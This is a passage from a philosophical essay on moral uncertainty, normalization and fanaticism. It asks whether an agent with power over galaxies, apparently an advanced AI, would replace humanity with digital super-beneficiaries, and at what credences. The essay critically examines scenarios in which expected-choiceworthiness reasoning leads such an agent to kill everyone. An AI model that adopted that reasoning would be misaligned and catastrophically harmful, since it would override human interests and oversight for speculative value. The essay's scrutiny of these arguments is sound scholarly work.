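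The critical-level views described earlier, on which a new life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some level, create a similar problem. Mogensen knows of no plausible view of this type with a critical level below zero, and he thinks there is a good case that the most plausible way of setting a positive level would put most lives well below it. If so, the humans in policy C make the world worse by existing, whereas super-beneficiaries could easily exceed the critical level. More generally, he notes that plausible theories are not spread evenly around the neutral position. For instance, nobody thinks that inequality is good in itself, so an agent that averages across theories will treat it as at least somewhat bad.

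### Fairness between groups

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to show that even someone who cares only about well-being can oppose replacing humanity. He begins with the argument that such a person must answer. Suppose one happy human uses as many resources as ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. Swapping the human for the ten raises both total and average well-being. The swap is also an improvement according to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, because ten minds at least as happy as the human replace one. Repeating the swap until no humans remain makes the world better at every step, so if "better than" is transitive, the world without humans is the best of them.

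Hong blocks this argument by giving priority to worse-off *groups*. The value of an outcome on his theory is

*g*(well-being of all super-beneficiaries) + *g*(well-being of all humans)

where *g* rises more and more slowly. Once super-beneficiaries have an enormous amount of well-being, a little more for humans can do more good than a lot more for them. If *g* is the square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient, the best share for humans is about 0.1%. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, it is about 0.01%, the same as in policy C. If *g* is a logarithm, humans should get half.

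His motivation is that many people already care about groups. For example, they would rather protect the last polar bears than build a shopping mall that would produce more total well-being. The theory's implications depend heavily on what counts as a group. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and something like the total view if all minds belong to one group. It could also seem to favour dividing people, because two groups with 500 units of well-being each score higher than one with 1,000. On this view, a society might improve things by oppressing its bald members just enough to make them a separate group.

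Hong prevents this by saying that outcomes containing different groups cannot be compared. His theory therefore gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but it also doesn't provide the number MEC needs to evaluate that choice.

The theory protects humans less on Bostrom's figures, where the efficiency gap is a factor of 10¹⁵ rather than 1,000. With the square root, policy C adds about 3 × 10⁹ to the humans' term and takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ from the super-beneficiaries', so it is worse than leaving humans nothing. The best human share is about 10⁻¹⁵ of the supercluster, or a hundredth of one star. Anyone certain of the theory would let humans keep that share, which still provides roughly 20 million times the sunlight that falls on Earth.

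An uncertain agent might not, because the theory's stakes grow without limit but only with the square root of the resources. A hundred times as many stars would make the human share ten times as important on Hong's theory and a hundred times as important on the total view. The logarithm has a different problem, which is that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Removing every human would therefore be infinitely bad, with the difficulties that infinite values bring. Yet one happy human would be enough to avoid the infinity, and going from that one person to a human share of half the supercluster improves the outcome by only about 52 units. The theory would therefore do little to protect any other humans.

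### Amplified theories

If theories measure choiceworthiness on a universal scale, we can give a human-protective theory stakes of any size by multiplying all its choiceworthiness values by some factor *k*. The resulting theory has the same verdicts as the original, but everything matters *k* times as much. MacAskill and colleagues accept that each such amplified version is a separate theory.

Suppose, as before, that the agent has 1% credence in the total view, *s* is 10⁻⁴, *V* is 10³⁸ and *H* is 10¹³. The expected gain from giving humans nothing is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ × 10³⁸ = 10³². On a theory that multiplies *H* by *k* = 10³⁰, our destruction is a loss of 10⁴³. A credence in that theory of just over 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, is therefore enough to reverse the result. For other values of *k*, the credence required is about 10¹⁹ ÷ *k*.

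An agent can resist such theories by having very low credence in them. Under the formula, credence has to fall faster than 1/*k* as *k* increases, or some amplified theory will determine what the agent chooses.

But the agent can amplify the total view too. If the agent also has a credence of 10⁻¹¹ in a total view multiplied by 10³⁰, that adds 10⁵³ to the case for replacement, while the amplified protective theory adds 10³² to the case against it. Multiplying both theories by the same factor leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Amplification helps humanity only if the agent is more inclined to amplify theories that protect humans than theories that don't.

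It may also leave MEC without an answer. Suppose the agent's credence that a theory's true factor is *k* falls off as 1/*k*², so that it has about 61% credence in *k* = 1, 15% in *k* = 2 and 7% in *k* = 3. These credences add up to 1, but the average value of *k* is

0.61 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which grows without limit. *H* is then infinite in expectation. If the agent treats the total view the same way, it has infinite expected stakes on both sides and no way to rank its options. Had its credences fallen off as 1/*k*³, the average would have been about 1.4 and amplification would hardly have mattered.

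The infinite average comes entirely from extremely large values of *k*. With the 1/*k*² pattern, ignoring every factor above 10³⁰ reduces the average to about 42. For policy C to win without amplifying the total view, the average would have to reach about 10¹⁹, which would require including factors with around seven billion billion digits. It is hard to imagine what evidence anyone could have about credences in factors that large.

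Critics of Pascal's wager similarly argue that many gods are possible, and that a god who rewards only unbelievers would give us a reason not to believe, just as a god who rewards belief gives us a reason to believe. Pascal's defenders can answer that the god who rewards only unbelievers is less credible because it looks like an invention. An amplified total view is harder to dismiss in this way. Baker points out that a theory and its amplifications give the same verdicts and explanations and are about equally simple, so we have little except raw intuition to tell us which is more likely. This applies to both the total view and a ban on killing.

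Many people feel intuitively that no number of happy new minds could make up for killing everyone, and an agent could take this as evidence that the protective theory has the very large *k* that policy C requires. But if the agent discovered ten times as many stars, *k* would have to be ten times larger, even though nothing about killing people would have changed.

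## Rescaling theories to give each an equal say, 2000 to 2025

Finding more stars would not strengthen the case for replacing humanity if every theory had a fixed amount of influence. Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). His principle of equity among moral theories gives every theory the same distance between the best and the worst option in a choice. If the worst option on each theory scores 0 and the best scores 1, then option A scores

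(CWᵢ(A) − minᵢ) ÷ (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

on theory *i*, where maxᵢ and minᵢ are the choiceworthiness of its best and worst options. The agent puts these scores into the usual formula for expected choiceworthiness. This is *range normalization*. It makes an exception for a uniform theory, on which all options are equally good, since rescaling that theory would mean dividing by zero.

Lockhart had elections in mind. Every qualified voter's ballot counts the same, even if some voters care far more about the result.

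### Applying it to the three policies

If humans find policy C about 90% as desirable as policy A, in line with Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, the rescaled scores are roughly these:

| | Human-protective theory | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| A: humans get everything | 1 | 0 |
| B: super-beneficiaries get everything | 0 | 1 |
| C: humans get 0.01% | 0.9 | 0.9999 |

If the agent's credence in the total view is *p* and the rest is in the protective theory, A has an expected score of 1 − *p*, B has *p*, and C has

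0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.9999*p* = 0.9 + 0.0999*p*

C beats A when *p* is above 0.1 ÷ 1.0999, or about 9%. It beats B when *p* is below 0.9 ÷ 0.9001, or about 99.99%. So the agent shares the universe if its credence in the total view is between these thresholds, and leaves humans everything if it is below 9%. Neither threshold depends on *V* or *H*. The upper threshold is so high because C is nearly as good as B on the total view, a fact that did nothing to protect humans under ordinary MEC.

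However, this depends on A being available. Suppose the agent can no longer give humans everything and must choose between B and C. C is now the worst option on the total view and scores 0, while B scores 1. The scores are reversed on the protective theory. The expected score of B is *p* and that of C is 1 − *p*, so the agent leaves humans nothing whenever its credence in the total view is above one half. Losing 0.01% of the resources now counts as much on the total view as the destruction of humanity does on the protective theory.

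An agent with 60% credence in the total view would therefore choose C if A were available and B if A were not, although it would never choose A. Adding a pointless option can reverse the result again. Suppose the agent could also kill everyone and leave the stars empty, which scores 0 on both theories. C then scores 0.9999 on the total view and 1 on the protective theory, so the agent goes back to sparing humans.

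This violates what MacAskill and colleagues call Contraction Consistency, the principle that removing options the agent would not have chosen should make no difference to which of the others it ought to choose. They take the violation seriously but don't think it is decisive. One reason to accept the principle is that people who violate it might accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that such arguments work. Another is that voting rules that violate it encourage people to misreport their preferences, but moral theories can't misreport anything.

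People can still manipulate the options, though. Someone who wanted an agent with 60% credence in the total view to choose to replace humanity would only have to make A unavailable.

### All conceivable options

The agent could instead rescale each theory over every conceivable option, so that removing one from the current choice would not affect the scaling. But the total view has no best conceivable option, because one can always add another happy person. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that Lockhart's rule gives no guidance about theories like this.

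Limiting the theory's values wouldn't solve the problem. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Sophie has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose best outcome is saving ten billion lives and whose worst is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. The other 1% is in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If each theory has the same range of value over all conceivable options, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. The rule is meant to give theories equal influence, but it requires Sophie to tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism is only one in a hundred million.

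The absolutist theory has so much influence because nearly every option is at the top or the bottom of its range. On the utilitarian theory, most options are close together and only a few are at the extremes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord therefore proposed giving theories the same variance instead, in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, so it depends on all the options. The rescaled score is

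(CWᵢ(A) − meanᵢ) ÷ standard deviationᵢ

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Statisticians call this a z-score and use it to compare quantities measured in different units. It works for many theories with no best or worst option, as long as the extreme values are rare enough for the variance to be finite.

Sepielli objected that Lockhart's choice to equalize the distance between the best and worst options was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the distance between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that variance is not arbitrary. The first is geometric. If one plots a theory's scores as a point in space, with one dimension for each option, a natural measure of the theory's influence is its distance from the nearest uniform theory, which scores every option the same and so has no influence. This distance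 is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories have equal influence when their variances are equal.

The second argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote decides an election. A theory's voting power is how much a tiny increase in the agent's credence in it would improve the agent's choices by that theory's standard, averaged over all the ways the agent's credence might otherwise be divided. Only normalizing by variance makes this average the same for every theory.

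The result hardly changes for policies A, B and C. If the three options count equally, C ranks first when the agent's credence in the total view is between about 9.5% and 99.99%. If only B and C are available, the agent again follows whichever theory it finds more likely.

### Counting options

Unlike range, variance also depends on how one divides up the options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which four options score 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another, so both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. If the agent then realizes that there are two morally equivalent ways of carrying out the fourth option and counts them separately, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses some of its influence when the agent rescales.

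Their solution is to give each option a size, called a *measure*, with all the sizes adding up to 1. If an option is split in two, its size is split too, so the variance stays the same however the options are counted, but someone still has to choose the sizes.

In the replacement case, an agent could carry out either B or C in billions of ways, depending on which minds it created and where it put them. If A were only one option among all of these, it might have almost no weight. Suppose B and C share the remaining weight equally and the agent has 60% credence in the total view. The agent would still choose C unless A's share were below about three in a billion. Sharing is therefore fairly robust to the choice of measure, but an agent that gave every possible arrangement of digital minds the same weight as "leave everything to the humans" could easily push A's share below that limit.

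Greaves and Ord leave the structural case open because whether the total view overpowers its rivals depends on whether one rescales by range or variance, over the available options or a wider set, and on the measure used. They call the details messy and omit the calculations.

They do claim that a structural approach can't avoid their weaker version of the Effective Repugnant Conclusion, because one can always imagine a larger population. But this is true only if the exchange rate between theories stays fixed as the population grows, a condition they state for their other results. An agent who rescales for each choice doesn't meet this condition. If she has 99% credence in the average view and is comparing just two populations, she will follow the average view however large the second one is.

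### Ignoring what is at stake

Baker objects that normalization prevents fanaticism only by ignoring real differences in stakes. He imagines an agent with equal credence in Peter Singer's view and in Dudeism. Singer argues in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that affluent people have extremely demanding duties to those in need. Dudeism, a self-described religion modelled on the hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, teaches people to take it easy. Baker thinks the agent should devote far more of her time and money to helping others than to bowling and drinking White Russians, but normalization gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's view.

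Anyone who finds the example too silly can suppose instead that the agent has half her credence in the claim that doing one thing is extremely important, and half in the claim that she should, in a very weak sense of "should", do something else. She can't do both, and surely she should do the thing that might be extremely important.

The same insensitivity could be fatal to humans. Suppose an agent has 49% credence that killing everyone would be an atrocity and 51% credence in an aesthetic theory on which an empty Earth would be very slightly prettier. If its only options are to kill everyone or do nothing, normalization implies that it should kill everyone. Ordinary MEC would favour doing nothing, because far more is at stake on the first theory. Normalization removes this protection along with the total view's advantage.

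MacAskill and colleagues answered this kind of objection in 2020, before Baker's paper. They recommend normalization only for theories that have no common scale. If there is no fact about how the stakes on two theories compare, the agent can't be ignoring one. They agree that if less is at stake on one theory, the agent should represent its stakes as lower, since letting a theory be outweighed isn't unfair to it.

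They use the total and average versions of utilitarianism to show why a neutral method is needed. Setting the two theories' stakes equal in a world with one person means the total version will decide almost every real choice about population, while setting them equal in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people means the average version will. When neither exchange rate is more accurate, it makes sense to look for one that favours neither theory.

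Baker knows that normalization was meant for theories without a common scale. He examines it as a remedy for fanaticism because its defenders also discuss it in that context and many people find it natural. If Singer's view and Dudeism do share a scale, the restriction means that his example doesn't count against normalization, but it also limits how much normalization can help humanity. Someone who thinks that killing one person is as bad as failing to create 1,250 happy ones has already compared the protective theory with the total view, so she can't normalize them just because she dislikes the result.

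The results are stranger when an agent can compare some theories but not others. MacAskill and colleagues would put the comparable theories on their common scale and rescale that scale as a whole, so the total view could still outweigh the other theories on it. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in the total view and nearly all the rest in the protective theory with *H* at 10¹³. If *V* is 10²⁰, these two theories together favour leaving humans nothing. Yet if A is still available, a credence of one in ten thousand in a ban on killing that has no common scale with them would be more than enough to make the agent choose C. A ban with 0.01% credence can therefore protect humans when a protective theory with 99% credence can't, simply because the ban is harder to compare with the total view.

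### Trimming the extremes

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) assume that the theories already share a scale. They change how the agent combines the scores instead of rescaling them. They also try to define fanaticism, because earlier work on machine ethics had used the word without a formal definition.

Their definition begins with a *dominant subset* of theories. A subset is dominant if the agent ranks its options exactly as it would if it had credence only in that subset, even though the remaining theories alone would produce a different ranking. This can be harmless. For example, if two theories with nearly equal credence are exactly opposed, a third with 1% credence may break the tie.

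A rule for combining theories is *k-fanatical* if, whatever theories and options the agent starts with, one could add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that would form a dominant subset. (This *k* is a credence, unlike the amplifying factor in the last section.) A rule is *Pascalian* if it is *k*-fanatical for every *k* between zero and one half, however small.

Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is Pascalian. An added theory with a tiny credence can determine the choice if its stakes, multiplied by that credence, exceed the difference between any two options on the original theories combined. The rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum score across theories is also Pascalian, because it ignores credences and a theory that gives low enough scores can determine the choice.

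They propose two alternatives. The *k-trimmed highest mean* discards the theories that give an option its lowest scores, up to a total credence of *k*, does the same for the highest scores, and averages the rest. The *highest median* uses only the option's middle score, with at most half of the agent's credence in theories that score the option higher and at most half in theories that score it lower.

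Their example is a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. Someone has collapsed in the room on the right and will die without help. There is a 50% chance that four people are in the room on the left, so going there would save two lives in expectation. The robot has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. It has 1% credence in a theory on which it has a very strong duty to rescue the person it can see, so going left scores −10,000 and going right scores −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so under MEC it goes right. If it trims 10% from each end, it discards the second theory and goes left. It also goes left if it uses the median.

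The evidence is this example and a set of proofs, with no simulations. The trimmed mean is fanatical only for credences above the amount trimmed. Szabo and colleagues say the highest median avoids fanaticism completely.

Neither rule leads to much sharing. Suppose the agent trims 10% and must choose between policies A, B and C, with *V* at 10²⁰ and *H* at 10¹³. If its credence in the total view is 10% or less, it discards that view and gives humans everything. At 11% it discards nothing, the total view outweighs the protective theory, and humans get nothing, so it never chooses C. An agent using the median makes the same switch at 50%. Szabo and colleagues accept that when an agent has more than half its credence in one theory, the median ignores every other theory, however high the stakes. They suspect that a moderate amount of trimming is best.

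The result about the median is also weaker than it sounds. To prove that a rule isn't fanatical in their sense, one needs only a single starting point from which low-credence theories can't take over. Their proof uses an agent that starts with just one theory. An agent that starts with two may be vulnerable:

| | Protective theory 1 (49.5%) | Total view (1%) | Protective theory 2 (49.5%) | Median |
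|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace humanity | 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Spare humanity | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

The agent is 99% sure that it should spare humanity, and each theory has the same amount at stake. It still replaces us, because the total view's scores are in the middle. Subtracting 10 from both of those scores leaves the stakes unchanged, but the medians become 4 and 5 and the agent spares us. Under MEC, shifting a theory's scores by a constant makes no difference. Szabo and colleagues' rules therefore require a common zero as well as a common unit, and even people who believe in a common unit may doubt that there is a common zero.

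### Settling the exchange rate oneself

Bargaining accounts, such as the one by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), drop comparisons between theories. Constructivists about comparisons keep them, but hold that the agent sets the exchange rate between theories through reasonable deliberation about what to do when unsure, rather than discovering it. This view falls between assuming a universal scale, which requires facts that nobody knows how to find, and normalization, which replaces judgement about the theories with a statistical formula.

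Greaves and Ord describe a permissive version that they call subjectivism. Each agent must settle on some way of comparing theories, but many are permissible and no rule picks out the right one. This resembles the view that rational people may begin with different degrees of belief, so long as those beliefs fit together. Greaves and Ord cite a theorem by Stefan Riedener that does for uncertainty about value roughly what the standard theorems of expected utility do for ordinary uncertainty. It shows that if an agent's preferences are coherent enough, one can represent them as maximizing expected value at some exchange rate between theories.

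An agent could begin with cases it finds easier to judge. Suppose it is evenly divided between the total view and the protective theory, and decides it would be willing to kill one person only if doing so created more than 1,250 happy ones. That threshold fixes the exchange rate between the theories, and multiplying gives the value of *H* for eight billion people. The rate stays the same when the options change, so removing policy A could not alter the choice between B and C.

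The agent could also work backwards from a firm conviction that it should choose C. If its credence in the total view is 1% and *V* is 10³⁸, it must then treat killing one person as worse than losing 10²² happy lives. Constructivism allows this, but the agent has to accept the same rate in every other choice. If a new argument reduced its credence in the protective theory to 1%, it would still have to refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone, even to create ten billion happy people. An agent that finds this absurd has a reason to lower the rate, and if it lowers the rate far enough, it will choose B. On the permissive version, an agent that settles on 1,250 lives per killing and gives our share of the stars to digital minds has made no mistake.

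## Whether tiny credences in vast stakes should decide, 2009 to 2025

Suppose an agent has settled on an exchange rate between theories, and the total view still outweighs every other theory at a very low credence. One could then object to multiplying value by credence, on the grounds that something so unlikely should not decide the matter, however much is at stake. Philosophers have mostly debated this objection for gambles in which the doubt is about facts.

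The best-known case comes from Bostrom's 2009 paper *Pascal's Mugging*. In Greaves and Ord's version, a mugger with no weapon asks for your wallet. He claims to have secret powers and promises you any finite amount of utility you name in return. He is almost certainly lying, but if you think there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that he isn't, handing over your wallet has the higher expected value as long as you ask for something worth more than 10²⁰ wallets.

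You might answer that the more someone promises, the less you believe him. If your credence fell fast enough as the promise grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade you. The same objection applies to amplified theories, but not to the total view, whose stakes depend on how many minds the stars could support. Finding more stars would raise those stakes without giving you a reason to think the total view less likely.

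*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that an ε chance of *V*, with nothing otherwise, is better than *v* for certain. The paper's main example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would spend the money on bed nets and certainly prevent one death. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that the donation would make this research succeed and so bring infinitely many blissful digital lives into existence.

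If one adds up well-being and maximizes the expected total, the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the $2,000 could otherwise save a billion people. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive but defends it. He also points out that rejecting the total view wouldn't remove the problem, because the average view and narrow person-affecting views lead to similar verdicts if one person could live for an arbitrarily long time.

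### A chain of good trades

The argument for fanaticism doesn't have to assume that one should maximize expected value. Suppose you can save ten billion people for certain. Someone offers to multiply the number by ten if you accept a 90% chance of success, with nobody saved if you fail. That seems a good trade. They then offer to multiply the new number by ten if you accept 90% of the current chance, and so on.

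| Trades accepted | Lives saved on success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁰ | 100% |
| 1 | 10¹¹ | 90% |
| 2 | 10¹² | 81% |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 35% |
| 28 | 10³⁸ | about 5% |
| 200 | 10²¹⁰ | about 7 in 10 billion |

If each trade is an improvement, then the last row is better than the first, and you should give up the certainty of saving ten billion people for a gamble that will almost certainly save nobody.

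Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give a version in which the probability falls in smaller steps. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After an hour and 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

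The argument has two premises. Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The other, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that a large enough increase in value always makes up for some fixed percentage cut in probability, which can be as small as you like. The increase need not be tenfold, and it can be larger each time the cut is repeated. Together, the premises imply that for any sure gain and any probability above zero, a large enough gain at that probability is better.

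An agent deciding whether to replace humanity doesn't have to go near the end of the chain. The chain reaches Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives after only 28 trades, at a probability of 5%. An agent who would accept each 10% cut in probability for about 4.3 times as many lives would go from ten billion lives for certain to a 1% chance of 10³⁸ in 44 trades. That agent could refuse every gamble with a chance below one in a thousand and still accept enough trades for a 1% credence in the total view to decide the matter.

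### The cost of getting off

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory implies that every trade in the chain is an improvement, and so that the last prospect is better than the first. A timid theory implies that at least one trade is not an improvement. A non-transitive theory implies that every trade is an improvement but that the last prospect is not better than the first.

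Rejecting transitivity would mean rejecting MEC, because MEC ranks options by the number it assigns to each, and "larger than" is transitive for numbers. Beckstead and Thomas leave the case for rejecting transitivity to other writers, though they admit that their arguments could be read as support for it.

Timidity seems more promising. A timid theory must imply that, at some point, no gain is large enough to justify a slightly lower probability. For instance, some lifespan might be long enough that the prospect of living that long is at least as good as that of living a trillion times longer with a probability 0.1% lower. Wilkinson concedes that this might seem a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism, especially if the point where larger gains stop justifying a lower probability is vague or unknown.

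He thinks timidity has worse consequences. Either it makes some rankings of gambles with the same structure depend on the size of the stakes, or it makes them absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. It can also make rankings depend on remote events that nobody can affect. If an extra happy life matters less the more happy lives there have already been, whether you should gamble on creating new lives might depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. And if you don't know much about such events, you might decline to rank the gamble above a sure thing even though you know you would rank it higher whatever you learned about them.

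Recklessness has problems of its own. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and saves two people if this happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite, but any prize you win is finite. If you maximize expected lives saved, you would therefore exchange any prize, once you knew what it was, for another turn. Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any guaranteed finite one. Beckstead and Thomas show that these problems affect recklessness in general, not only expected value theory.

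*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021, final version 2023) criticises the arguments about remote events. These arguments rely on general principles, such as that what you can't affect shouldn't change your ranking of options, or that you should already prefer what you know you would prefer after learning more. Russell objects that these principles conflict with fanaticism too, although narrower versions can support it. The principle about learning conflicts with fanaticism in the St Petersburg game, where a fanatic knows in advance that she will want to exchange her prize for a new turn, but before the coin lands has no reason to prefer that turn to the one she already has.

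Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the argument from ancient Egypt against Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that one can't fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up one of three plausible principles: that "better than" never goes in a circle, a minimal principle about one option dominating another, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. But he adds that turning this into an argument *for* fanaticism takes much more contentious premises, and that even then it supports only a weak version. So the case against a complete ban on fanatical choices seems stronger than the case for always making them.

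One might also refuse to choose between these theories. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, a 2024 blog post, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory is a tool we may put down when it leads to paradox. People managed without it for most of history. This is a good answer for the person on her deathbed, who can stop trading. It is less help to an agent with power over galaxies, because most of the choices it has to make involve huge values.

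### Mugging or insurance

Greaves and Ord discuss whether overpowering is a reason to reject expected value reasoning about moral theories. They begin with a case where it clearly would be. Suppose someone has a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire for fun is wonderful, and is more than 99.9999% confident that it is extremely bad. No acceptable rule would let the first view determine what this person should do, however much value it assigns to burning cats.

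They then point out that Pascal's mugging causes similar trouble when the doubt is purely about facts. Third, they argue that this isn't a reason to abandon expected utility altogether, since it explains very well why people insure their homes against events with a probability well below 1%. They suggest looking for a change that mainly affects absurdly low probabilities of absurdly high stakes.

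The answer then depends on whether a given case is more like insurance or more like mugging. Greaves and Ord think that adding a person, reducing the risk of extinction and settling space are all like insurance. They suggest that an honest inquirer's credence in the total view should be at least about 1%, which is far above a sensible credence in the mugger's claim or in the goodness of burning cats. They also think that the total view's recommendations in the three cases aren't repugnant and at most override mild preferences against them.

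Fifth, they suggest that the weaker version of the Effective Repugnant Conclusion, in which every life is barely above the agent's averaged critical level, may be more like Pascal's mugging. It follows at any credence above zero in the total and critical-level views, and many people find it strongly repugnant. They say this conclusion might justify modifying the rule in extreme cases, but they don't think the modification should affect their more mundane results.

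The two reasons support opposite conclusions when the choice is whether to replace humanity. A 1% credence is comparable to the chance of a house fire, so in that respect acting on it is like buying insurance. But killing everyone is about as repugnant as an act can be, and the agent's other theories strongly oppose it. A homeowner pays a premium that she can easily afford, whereas this agent would sacrifice eight billion lives, none of them its own, for a policy that it thinks has a 99% chance of being worthless.

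A change that only affects tiny probabilities would not protect humanity from an agent with 1% credence in the total view. That would require a rule that responds to what the agent does to people, or to how bad the act is on the theories the agent finds most likely, and not just to how improbable the total view is. Greaves and Ord don't offer such a rule, but they think it isn't unreasonable to take even their mundane results as a reason to reject expected value for moral uncertainty. They add that someone who does this must suppose that moral and empirical uncertainty have a deep structural difference.

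Their 1% figure is also less threatening than it looks. They support it by noting that the total view is a natural extension of plausible views about fixed populations, that a sizeable minority of specialists accept it, and that every alternative has counterintuitive implications of its own. These points support a theory of value, and an agent can accept that theory and still think it wrong to kill people for the sake of a better outcome. If an agent has 1% credence in the total view, and thinks that if the view is true there is a 10% chance that nothing limits what one may do to promote value, its credence in total utilitarianism is 0.1%. That is roughly the break-even credence for leaving humans 0.01% of the resources if *V* is 10²⁰. If *V* is 10³⁸, the break-even credence is about 10⁻²¹, and the distinction between the total view and total utilitarianism makes no practical difference.

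The comparison with insurance is also weaker in another respect. A common argument for maximizing expected value is that if you accept the same gamble many times, your average result will almost certainly be close to the gamble's expected value. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that you only live once, so you may never make enough decisions for a tiny chance to pay off. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, and that if they all take good long shots, some will succeed.

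This reply assumes that the gambles succeed or fail independently, as house fires usually happen independently, but gambles on the same moral theory don't. If the total view is false, it is false in every galaxy and for every agent, so a million agents who sacrificed their populations for it would all have been wrong. Repeating the gamble therefore doesn't spread the risk. Expected value may still be the right rule for such choices, but it can't be justified by saying that gains and losses average out over the long run.

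### Borrowing a cure

In their 2020 book, MacAskill and colleagues answer the charge of fanaticism by arguing that the problem also arises under ordinary uncertainty. They say that the best solution to it there will probably also be the best one for uncertainty about moral theories, so fanaticism is "not a distinctive problem for moral uncertainty". Baker examines the proposed solutions and doubts that any of them will transfer easily to moral uncertainty.

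The simplest way to stop tiny credences from deciding is to ignore any probability below some threshold. According to Baker, there are several serious objections to this in the literature. Yoaav Isaacs imagines a lottery ticket that almost certainly pays a penny but carries a tiny chance of doom. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities has to treat the ticket as a free penny. Petra Kosonen argues that such a person must either accept options that are dominated by others or be open to a series of trades that costs them money for nothing. Pietro Cibinel argues that they must either remain fanatical in some cases or have preferences that go in circles.

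Nicholas Smith argues that people may ignore small probabilities because they have limited time and computing power. Nobody can assign perfectly precise probabilities, he says, so a reasonable rule must allow a margin of error, and a probability within that margin of zero may count as zero. Wilkinson objects that this new rule needs its own margin of error. If we may ignore any probability below ε, we should also be able to ignore any below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them.

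Even if these objections fail, the threshold would have to be above 1% to protect humanity from an agent with 1% credence in the total view. Wilkinson cites studies suggesting that people ignore chances this large and are wrong to do so. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

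A lower threshold could even make things worse for humans. It would keep the total view but remove theories, such as an absolute ban on killing, that might have protected us even at a credence of one in a trillion. The result would also depend on how the agent counts theories. If it split its 1% credence in the total view equally among twenty thousand versions, each with a slightly different account of well-being, each version would have a credence of one in two million. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent would ignore every version unless it counted them as one theory.

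Another remedy is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets cautious people give less weight to the chance of a good result. Suppose a coin toss pays 10 units of utility for heads and nothing for tails, so its ordinary expected utility is 5. One of Buchak's cautious agents squares the probability of heads, so the toss is worth only (0.5)² × 10 = 2.5 to her.

This can make a large difference to policy C, which leaves humans 0.01% of the resources. For simplicity, let C count as zero on both theories. Giving everything to digital minds then gains *sV* if the total view is true and loses *H* if the protective theory is true. If the agent squares its credence *p* in the total view, it prefers to leave humans nothing only if

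*p*² > *H* ÷ (*H* + *sV*)

The right-hand side is the old break-even credence, so the new one is its square root. With *H* at 10¹³ and *V* at 10²⁰, the break-even credence rises from about 0.1% to about 3.2%, so an agent with 1% credence in the total view now spares us. But if *V* is 10³⁸, it rises only from 10⁻²¹ to about 3 in 100 billion.

Baker's general objection explains why. Either caution leaves a small probability above zero, and large enough stakes still outweigh the caution, or it reduces the probability to zero, and the theory has all the problems of ignoring small probabilities. Risk weighting also assumes that replacing humanity is the gamble and C is the safe choice. On the total view, leaving resources to humans is a certain loss, and a cautious total utilitarian might want to insure against a universe with too little well-being.

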